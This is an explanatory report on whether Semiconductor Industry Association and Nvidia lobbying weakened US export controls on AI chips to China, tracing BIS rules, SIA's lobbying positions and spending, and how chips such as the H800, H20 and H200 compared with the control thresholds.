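# Does Semiconductor Industry Association lobbying weaken US export controls on AI chips?

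## The association, the export controls and the charge against it

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) is the main trade body of American chipmakers. Its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022) says that it represents 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of chip firms outside the United States. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the chips used to build and run AI models. Critics say that SIA and its members, above all Nvidia, the leading designer of those chips, have kept the restrictions weaker than national security requires. SIA answers that broad controls applied by the United States alone cost its members the revenue that pays for research and let foreign rivals take the market.

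### A trade body for many kinds of chipmaker

SIA's directors come from its member companies. In September 2025, SIA's *Board of Directors* (2025) page listed twenty company executives, sixteen of them chief executives, plus SIA's own president. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, held that company's seat. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, which also sells AI chips, held AMD's. She chaired the board in 2026, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. SIA elected John Forsyth of Cirrus Logic as the next chair (*John Forsyth, Cirrus Logic President and CEO, Elected Chair*, 2026).

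Most of the companies on that board have no advanced AI chip to sell to China. Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, for example, mainly make analog chips, which handle signals such as sound, temperature and voltage. Export controls can still hurt them, because China retaliates. Its commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips in September 2025. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, lists this among several retaliatory measures.

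Nvidia is thus one voice among twenty at SIA. It also lobbies in its own name and belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, so its successes are not necessarily SIA's. The council led an industry letter to Congress against new chip legislation in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

The association is small. CEO Update's *Michael Robbins to lead chip group; more departures and arrivals* puts its revenue at $16 million, which has to cover much more than China. SIA's website lists twelve policy areas, including export control, chip subsidies, tax, trade, immigration and environmental rules, so its total lobbying spending does not show how much it spends on export controls.

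### How the government controls a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its rules set technical limits, called control thresholds. If a chip exceeds a threshold, a company needs an export licence to ship it to the countries the rule covers. The exporter checks the chip against the threshold, then checks the destination and the buyer, and applies to BIS for a licence if the sale needs one.

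BIS decides the application under the review policy for that destination. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, which the October 2022 rule set for advanced AI chips going to China, it refuses unless there is good reason to approve. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS clarified in October 2023 that a presumption of denial still allows case-by-case approval.

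The flow of chips can therefore change a lot while the text of the rule stays the same. In a 2025 history of the controls for The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy, Noah Berman and Eliot Chen reported that licence approvals had slowed sharply and that tens of thousands of applications were waiting. BIS had lost at least 30 percent of its export policy and licensing staff. In 2026 approvals were plentiful. According to a House committee, the government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, and CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) adds that some were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms. Approval does not guarantee a sale, though. Nvidia reported that sales in China of the H200, one of its older AI chips, brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second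 quarter of 2026.

BIS can act quickly and without public debate. In August 2022 officials privately told Nvidia that two of its chips now needed licences, weeks before any general rule was issued. In November 2026 BIS issued a 132-page "interim final rule" on overseas data centres and cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority to skip prior notice and comment, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Without a comment period before a rule takes effect, companies that want to shape it have to lobby in private, and their lobbying may leave no public document.

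The Departments of Defense, State and Energy and the White House also take part in BIS's decisions, so a lobbyist who persuades the Commerce Department may still fail. One person told The Wire China that during the debate over the 2023 update, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia keep selling a chip "basically equivalent" to one it was already shipping to China, and the other three departments and the White House rejected the idea.

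US export controls also apply outside the United States. In 2019 the first Trump administration restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei, but suppliers avoided the restriction by arguing that goods not shipped from the United States were not US exports. The administration responded in 2020 by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. Other governments can add their own controls, which makes the policy multilateral. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, three months after the United States imposed its own restrictions.

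Congress can write controls into statute, and often attaches them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill. The president can also decide a matter directly. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service said this arrangement might conflict with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with a statute that forbids BIS to charge fees for licences.

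### The controls from 2022 to 2026

- **October 2022:** BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips going to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for the equipment to make such chips.
- **October 2023:** BIS extends the requirement to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to fall just below the 2022 threshold.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, a licensing system for the whole world with three tiers of countries; the Trump administration withdraws it in May, before companies have to comply.
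- **Spring 2025:** BIS requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, which amounts to a ban; the administration reverses course that summer.
- **January 2026:** A new rule allows licensed sales to China of the more powerful H200, and licences follow in May.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricts chip sales to overseas data centres with ties to countries under US arms embargoes, and requires licences for five more countries, among them Singapore and Malaysia.
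- **Late 2026:** Bills for tighter controls wait in the defence bill for 2027.

Those bills include the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking on advanced chips, and the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to restrict chipmaking equipment. In July, their backers moved to add three such measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

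### Three claims inside one charge

Politicians of both parties have accused the government of giving way to chip companies. In 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, under its Republican chair Michael McCaul, criticised BIS for too often putting the commercial interests "of single companies before national security". In September 2026 the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren said the country should not let "tech billionaires like Nvidia's Jensen Huang", then the company's chief executive, "negotiate away our export controls". The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could write the BIS rules into law to counter pressure from China and from industry "to dilute or reverse such rules".

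The accusation contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that SIA and its members sought looser rules. Letters, public statements and testimony can settle this if read carefully. On the day of the October 2022 rule, SIA said it understood the security goal and asked the government to act "in a targeted way" and together with international partners. Many people who favour strong controls also want allies to join, but a request to wait for reluctant allies can amount to a request for no rule, at least for a while, and the Dutch and the Japanese were reluctant in 2022. Nvidia's position seems to have been blunter. "They wanted no line to be drawn," a former senior Commerce official told The Wire China.

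The separate claim that the lobbying changed the rules is much harder to establish, since it requires some idea of what the government would have done otherwise. From 2022 to January 2025 the controls mostly tightened, while Nvidia objected. The best-known loosening, on the H20 in the summer of 2025, came after Huang had met the president. It also came during trade talks in which the US was seeking rare earth minerals from China, and under an AI adviser, David Sacks, who already thought parts of the Biden policy went too far. Each of these could explain the decision, and they could all have contributed.

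Lobbying can also prevent a rule from being proposed, which the chronology above would not show. Berman and Chen describe something like this among the makers of chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research cooperated with the government up to a point and, according to one person familiar with the discussions, convinced many officials that "smart, targeted regulations" were possible. The same person thought that this had let the companies keep a great deal of business in China, and that it "may actually have been a mistake". This suggests that the equipment makers' quieter campaign achieved more than Nvidia's, though it is one anonymous source's judgement and concerns equipment, not AI chips.

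Evidence about lobbying cannot settle the remaining claim, that the changes harmed national security. That depends on how much the permitted chips could do, how many reached China, and what Chinese buyers would have used instead. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the diffusion rule at the Defense Department under Biden, told The Wire China that the more American technology is in circulation, the more likely some of it is to end up in China, but that tighter restrictions could open markets for Chinese companies to fill. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the Chinese military will get the computing it needs with or without the H20, and that the controls are really about economic competition.

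Controls can also be weak for reasons other than lobbying. Thea Kendler, who was in charge of export administration at BIS under Biden, said that officials did the best they could with information that kept changing, so they had to keep updating the rules. For the charge to be fully true, all three claims must be true of the same decision. It isn't enough that SIA opposed one rule, Nvidia got what it wanted on another, and some other gap in the controls helped China.

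### Who takes which side

Support for strong controls crosses party lines in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November 2026 rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), and Senate Democrats campaigned that autumn for the bills in the defence package. The Trump administration's position is less clear. Its officials say that the most advanced chips must stay out of China, but they have licensed older ones and argue that American technology should dominate the world market. Technology companies are not unanimous either. Industry groups lobbied hard against the bills in September 2026, but the AI developer Anthropic was a notable exception, according to an Axios report cited by Roll Call.

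Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, defend strong controls. So does Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington institute, though he has some sharp criticism of how the government designed them. In an interview with The Wire China in late 2023, Allen said that either of two opposite policies would make sense. The United States could sell China nearly everything and put the profits into staying ahead, or it could sell almost nothing and so deny China the tools it needs to replace American suppliers. He thought the worst choice was to announce an intention to hold China back and then leave the tools on sale, since this gives China every reason to become self-sufficient without stopping it from doing so. In his view, the 2022 controls had roughly this effect, because companies went on selling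 China much of the chipmaking equipment that Washington wanted to keep from it. But he did not think stricter licensing alone would have solved the problem, because the controls also needed other supplier countries to take part.

Allen also criticized the chip threshold. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast at both processing and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the processing speed, slowed the data exchange, and went on selling its chips. Allen saw little sign that the slower data exchange hurt Chinese AI developers much.

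Other writers at CSIS are much closer to the industry's position. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell attacked a 2025 proposal that would have given American customers first refusal on AI chips before a company could export them. Howell accepts that some controls had a bipartisan security case in 2022. But he argues that the government then extended them into areas where the security interest was "questionable at best", and that the new proposal would protect American chip buyers more than the country. The piece appeared in the institute's Perspectives on Innovation series, so neither Howell's view nor Allen's should be cited as that of CSIS.

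Neither Allen nor Howell mentions SIA. Allen criticizes the officials who set the threshold and, less directly, Nvidia for designing chips to fit beneath it. Howell, who argues the other side, quotes Nvidia and White House officials.

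## What the lobbying record shows

SIA publishes its letters and comments, so anyone can compare its requests with what the government did next. Five positions it has taken since the October 2022 rule are most relevant to the charge that its lobbying weakens export controls.

| When | SIA's position | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Asked for simpler rules, matching controls in allied countries, and drafts for comment before new rules | BIS tightened the controls in October 2023, again without publishing a draft |
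| July 2023 | Asked for no further restrictions until officials had consulted industry more fully | BIS went ahead with the October 2023 rules |
| January and April 2025 | Objected to the AI diffusion rule | The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 |
| September 2025 | Asked Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill for 2026 | Congress left it out |
| March 2026 | Opposed the Chip Security Act | Congress was still considering it in mid-November 2026 |

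### Two defeats in 2023

BIS put the October 2022 rule into force before inviting comments. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) submitted seventeen pages. It accepted that "targeted" controls were necessary and commended the government for seeking allies' cooperation, but complained that the rules were complex, with nine versions of the foreign direct product rule alone. SIA warned that foreign companies, unsure which version applied, would avoid American parts even where no control prohibited their use.

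SIA's boldest request was for a temporary licensing policy that would apply if BIS could not persuade other supplier countries to adopt similar controls. The policy would have let American companies keep serving Chinese customers for civilian purposes whenever foreign rivals readily offered an equivalent. This would have loosened the controls, but the clauses SIA cited deal mainly with chipmaking equipment and with Americans who help Chinese factories make chips. SIA acknowledged that, for high-performance chips, the foreign direct product rule already narrowed the gap between American and foreign sellers. The request would therefore have helped equipment makers more than Nvidia.

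SIA probably does not deserve credit for the Dutch and Japanese agreement later that month, since it had just thanked American officials for pursuing one. SIA also asked BIS to publish significant rules as drafts first, but BIS issued rules without doing so in October 2023 and again in November 2026.

In July 2023, while the administration was preparing new restrictions, SIA publicly asked it to hold off. Three months later BIS restricted the A800 and H800 anyway. The Wire China described an attempt to soften the rules, in which Commerce proposed sparing a chip much like one already on sale, but the attempt failed. A critic might still suspect lobbying because the new limits left room for the H20.

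### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in its last days in office to stop China from getting American AI chips, or computing time on them, through third countries. Close allies could buy the chips almost freely, while countries under US arms embargoes, including China, could buy practically none. For most of the world, the rule limited how much computing power each country could import.

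SIA objected to the rule before it was published. It said officials should not rush such a rule "out the door" during a presidential transition, especially before they had properly consulted industry. SIA objected again in April, and the new administration withdrew the rule in May.

SIA got the withdrawal it wanted, but Nvidia and Oracle had also attacked the rule, and governments in the middle tier resented their ranking. The Commerce Department cited damage to relations with those countries as one reason for the withdrawal. Trump was also about to visit the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted large numbers of American chips. The new administration hardly needed lobbying to agree with SIA's argument that a departing administration should leave so large a decision to its successor.

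### The GAIN AI Act: American buyers first

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, got the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers a right of first refusal, into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2026. In September 2025, SIA's president wrote to the leaders of both chambers asking them to remove it (Neuffer 2025). He wrote that under the act, the government would deny an export licence by default unless the company could certify that no American buyer wanted the chips and that the sale would not disrupt supply.

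Neuffer thought no company could make such a promise. He argued that any American could halt an export indefinitely by signalling interest in buying, and that the months it normally takes to make a chip to order might count as a "backlog". Applicants, he said, would have to publish confidential information about prices and customers. He also complained that the bill covered chips that needed no licence at the time, such as those in game consoles, extended restrictions to more than 140 additional countries, and would write into law technical thresholds that were already out of date.

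Congress could have met many of these objections by redrafting the bill, but Neuffer asked for its removal. He also rejected its purpose, saying that American AI developers did not need it to get enough chips.

Banks and Elizabeth Warren, who supported the bill, instead presented it as a way to put American startups and universities ahead of buyers in China. Supporters argued that because AI chips were scarce, every chip sold abroad was one that an American developer could not use. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of AI chips, also backed the bill. Their support fits Thomas Howell's complaint that the bill would mostly protect American chip buyers, though it could do that and still keep chips out of China.

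SIA stepped up its campaign while the defence bill was on the Senate floor, according to Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights 'America First' export control proposal*. The Senate passed the bill in October with Banks's language in it. The House version did not contain the provision, and the two chambers dropped it in December when they settled the final text. By then Nvidia had fought it in its own name and White House officials had urged members of Congress to reject it. SIA may have helped to keep the provision out of the House bill, but its letter did not stop the Senate from passing it.

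### The Chip Security Act: location checks

The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. As introduced in May 2025, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled AI chips have a way of verifying their location before companies export them. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to an unauthorized location.

The toughest option would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online. A chip could report a false position, so engineers have proposed timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within a thousandth of a second cannot be more than about 150 kilometres away. With servers in the right places, this could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was not in Malaysia, though it would not give an address.

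In March 2026 SIA opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia told him otherwise. He told MIT Technology Review that its representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to comment or confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

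Foster is a party to the dispute, and he is recalling conversations that left no written record. Even if he recalls them correctly, SIA's statement may not have been false, because Nvidia's people were talking about Nvidia's chips and SIA represents many manufacturers. Making a chip report its location is also easier than making it do so reliably when a smuggler has it.

Still, Nvidia designs most of the chips that the bill is meant to track. If its engineers thought the checks were workable, Congress would have wanted to hear that from SIA's most important member on this subject. Nvidia had also announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, a product that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

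### The defence bill for 2027

In mid-November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027. A related bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips going to China, much as it can with arms sales. Supporters got it into the defence bill in July. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that by late September the two companies were lobbying the administration to have the chip provisions removed or softened.

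The House and the Senate still have to agree on one text, and they dropped the GAIN AI Act at that stage the year before.

### How much money, and for what

The largest sum in this debate comes from the CBS News investigation *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (December 1, 2026). CBS reported that Tim Teter, who has long held Nvidia's seat on SIA's board, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China, and that he helped direct SIA's lobbying as part of it.

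A former SIA official went further and said that Teter had co-opted the association to oppose stricter controls, according to a summary of the investigation by Turner (2026), in *Brian Mast*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called SIA "a very vocal advocate on loosening controls". If the former official is right, Nvidia may have more influence over SIA's positions than its one seat among twenty suggests. But an analog chipmaker has its own reasons to fear Chinese retaliation, so SIA's opposition to new controls does not by itself show that Nvidia was directing the association.

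The $10.5 million includes more than SIA's spending. Turner puts SIA's 2025 lobbying at $1.8 million, a record for the association, including $250,000 for outside firms. Nvidia reported $4.97 million that year. The two total about $6.8 million, and Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found nothing in the filings to explain the other $3.7 million. CBS may have counted a longer period or more organisations. The filings don't support citing the full sum as SIA's spending, or as one year's spending by SIA and Nvidia.

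Even the $1.8 million covers much more than chips for China. For the first quarter of 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) disclosed $500,000 of lobbying under nine headings, with the same three lobbyists under each. The AI diffusion rule and the controls on advanced chips appear under "Defense", and export licences under "Trade". The other headings include immigration, taxes, environmental rules and workforce training. SIA gave one total for all nine and did not have to state which side it took on any item. For the third quarter of 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) reported $400,000 under the same nine headings.

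The total can also be too low. SIA uses a method based on tax law that counts contacts with Congress, the White House and cabinet secretaries but leaves out most lower-ranking officials. SIA could lobby the BIS staff who draft the rules extensively without increasing the total.

Nvidia's lobbying grew much faster, from four lobbyists in 2022 to 34 by 2025, according to Turner. Lobbying also grew across the technology industry. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes companies spending record amounts and courting the president in person.

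### Nvidia's own access

Nvidia won its biggest concessions by dealing directly with the administration. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, even though Jensen Huang already had access to the president. Huang met Trump again in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly linked the change to a deal with China over rare earths. In August Trump said he had asked for 20 percent of the proceeds and Huang had bargained him down to 15.

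By Trump's account, Nvidia negotiated terms directly with him. It is unclear whether he would have kept the ban without Huang's visits, because he also wanted the rare earths.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, again in return for a share of the proceeds. BIS still had to settle the conditions, and Teter took part in that work. He described his role to House investigators on December 2, 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

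Around early 2026, Teter said, he received the draft national security conditions from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. To help Kessler, he passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. He combined the companies' edits into a single position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several government agencies.

This is the most specific evidence of access in the record. Prospective Chinese buyers commented on the security conditions for their own purchases, with the seller's help and at least the regulator's acquiescence. But the committee's Republican majority chose and worded these points, and its heading, that "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write" the conditions, goes beyond the evidence under it. The summary does not identify any edit that BIS accepted. Agencies often ask companies whether a condition is workable, and Kessler may have wanted only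 that. CBS News published the full transcript five days later in *Read the full transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter's testimony*.

Teter also said he had asked BIS enforcement officials about their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, and that they had told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss it. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026).

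Senior Democrats on two committees have opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Lutnick is also due to answer senators' questions about Nvidia's chip sales to China, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

### Timing and cause

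SIA lost in 2023 but won in 2025, though its arguments had hardly changed and its reported spending had risen only modestly. The larger changes were a new president, who liked to bargain over export controls, and Nvidia's much bigger lobbying operation. Both came at about the same time, so the timing alone is not enough to tell which mattered more, and it gives little reason to think that SIA made the difference.

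The industry did not always win under the new president, either. The Trump administration imposed the H20 restriction in the first place. A Republican Senate passed the GAIN AI Act over SIA's objections, and BIS tightened the rules again in November 2026.

These defeats do not prove that lobbying was useless, because the rules might have been stricter without it. Checking would require drafts from before and after the lobbying, which the government rarely releases. The H200 conditions are a promising exception, because investigators could compare Kessler's draft with the Chinese companies' edits and the conditions BIS finally imposed to see which changes survived. They would learn a good deal about Nvidia and its customers, but probably not much about SIA.

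## What comparisons of the chips show

The government publishes its control thresholds and Nvidia publishes specifications for most of its chips, so working out what each rule allowed the company to sell in China mostly requires comparing numbers. The rules allowed Nvidia to sell a great deal there in the first year.

### The 2022 threshold and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two limits, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both. The first was a processing power of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. The bureau later refined this measure and named it total processing performance. The second was an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second, adding both directions together and excluding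 the chip's connections to its own working memory.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 times 16). It exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Because of that score and that speed, Nvidia needed a licence to sell it in China. The A800 was an A100 with the exchange speed reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. Its score was also 4,992, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

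The H100 and H800 show the weakness more clearly. The H100 has a processing score of about 15,800 and exchanges data at 900 gigabytes per second. The H800 had the same score, more than three times the limit, but it was legal to sell because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI training mostly doesn't.

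The interconnect test did have a technical rationale. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave fast processors idle. The test also spared powerful gaming chips, which lack fast links. Thea Kendler of BIS said in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* (2022) that the agency had kept the measures narrow to limit their effect on commerce. She said they were meant "to only apply to the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today".

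The A100 exceeded the processing limit by 4 percent and met the interconnect limit exactly. BIS seems to have set the limits to cover a chip already on the market, so Nvidia had to lower only one of the two figures to fall outside the controls.

### The 2023 repair and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect test. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. The new rule required a licence for any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more, regardless of how slowly it exchanged data with other chips. This ended legal sales of the A800 and H800 to China.

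BIS also worried that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers and combine them. It could have lowered the processing limit to 1,600, but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that this alone would have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government did not want to control. BIS therefore added performance density as a criterion, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. More advanced manufacturing fits more computing into each square millimetre, so density roughly indicates how modern a chip is.

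For data-centre chips going to China, the new rule had two levels of control:

- **Full licence:** a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Advance notice to BIS:** a total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

An exporter giving notice had to wait up to 25 days while officials decided whether to object.

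The H20 fell below both levels. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a total processing performance of 2,368, about 1 percent under 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, a little under 3.2. If either figure had been slightly higher, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before shipping. The H20 was much further from needing a full licence.

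Nvidia reached these figures by using the H100's silicon with many of its processing cores switched off. This lowers performance density as well as performance, because the area of the inactive cores still counts. BIS had added the density test to catch small, efficient chips that buyers might combine, and it was less well suited to a large chip running at part of its capacity.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Licence under 2022 limits? | Licence under 2023 limits? |
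|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |

The memory figures for the A100 and A800 are for the 80-gigabyte versions. The processing scores are lower than Nvidia's advertised speeds would suggest because BIS doesn't count the speed gained by skipping zeros in a calculation. For example, Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H200, which assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. Without that assumption, the speed is about 990 trillion, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives the approximate score.

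The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's processing score, so the 2023 rule forced a large cut. But BIS had stopped testing interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia could restore it to the H100's 900 GB/s. Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory, and the H20's is higher than the H100's.

### What the permitted chips could do

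The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), its engineers call the cut in bandwidth between chips in the same server "significant" and explain how they designed around it. They gave each server eight fast network connections to other servers. During training, they avoided splitting individual calculations across several chips, since that requires constant exchange of data. They also scheduled the work so that chips could keep computing while data was in transit.

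DeepSeek therefore had to put some engineering effort into working around the interconnect limit and probably lost some efficiency, but it still trained a leading model. Its account can't show how much better it would have done with H100s, or with more chips of any kind. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

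The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours stronger controls, published an analysis in April 2025 arguing against further sales of the H20. The think tank said that the H20 was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, and that the H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it.

IFP took that figure, which is often quoted as its own estimate, from Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They published it before the H20 went into mass production, so it wasn't a measurement of chips in use by Chinese companies. It is plausible, though. A language model has to read a huge number of stored values from memory to produce each new word, and the speed of reading often limits how fast it can answer. The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly a fifth higher than the H100's, about the same as the claimed advantage.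 The H100 is far ahead on work that depends on raw calculation, such as most of a model's initial training.

IFP argued that this division between training and inference no longer protected the American lead. Developers now have models generate large amounts of text during training, both as practice material and so the models can learn by trial and error. A chip that is good at inference can therefore help build a model as well as run one. BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 thresholds around training, and IFP recommended adding a limit on memory bandwidth.

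The H20 would be a poor choice for the weapons simulations that BIS also cited as a reason for the controls, because it performs only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with 34 trillion for the H200.

### The H200 rule

The H200 would have needed a full licence under the 2023 limits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have refused it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips sent from the United States to users in China or Macau. It applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Nvidia had fitted its chips to the government's limits in 2022 and 2023, whereas the 2026 rule set limits above chips that already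 existed.

To qualify, an exporter must certify that:

- American customers won't face delays, and production for China won't take factory capacity needed for chips for American users.
- Shipments of the chip to China won't exceed half of those to customers in the United States, measured by total processing performance.
- The chips aren't for military or weapons use, and the buyer will screen anyone using them remotely.
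- An independent American laboratory will check a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.

Jeffrey Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders estimated that these terms would allow China the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, or nearly as much computing power as OpenAI was using worldwide in late 2025. The 50 percent cap counts every H200 shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale, including those shipped in the years when China could not buy it. They estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85 percent of them to American customers, so the cap would allow 850,000 for China. AMD's chip accounts for the rest of the total.

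Each H200 also has more than six times the processing score of an H20, so the 2026 rule opened a much larger gap in the controls than the one that had allowed H20 sales. CNAS thought the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". Buyers in China can pass the chips on to others, and a banned organisation can rent computing time without possessing any chips. The rule relies on Chinese cloud companies to screen their customers, but Chinese law requires those companies to assist the military and security services. CNAS also doubted that an exporter could honestly promise not to affect American supply when chip factories and memory makers were already short of capacity.

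These are estimates of what the rule permits. CNAS noted that Chinese customs officials had reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country. Nvidia later reported very little revenue from H200 sales in China, which is consistent with that account.

### Compliance or evasion

SemiAnalysis called the H20 a way around the restrictions, and BIS wrote in 2023 about preventing "technical workarounds". The industry replies that designing a chip to a published limit is compliance, since a limit that defines which chips companies need permission to sell also defines which ones they don't. BIS could have restricted all sales of AI chips to China if it had wanted to stop them.

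The law supports the industry on this point. CSET says that Nvidia "legally developed" its chips for China, and Emily Benson writes in CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* that the company "engineered" the A800 and H800 to comply. In 2023 a commenter suggested to BIS that good compliance programmes reduced the need for more controls. BIS replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written", which is close to the industry's point. BIS had also said from the start that it wanted to preserve ordinary trade, so it must have expected some weaker chips to remain on sale.

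The H800's design doesn't show that anyone lobbied for a weak rule, and it has little to do with SIA, which doesn't design chips. Critics can still object that Nvidia put its sales ahead of the rule's purpose. Nvidia knew that the government wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, and the H800 left most of that ability intact.

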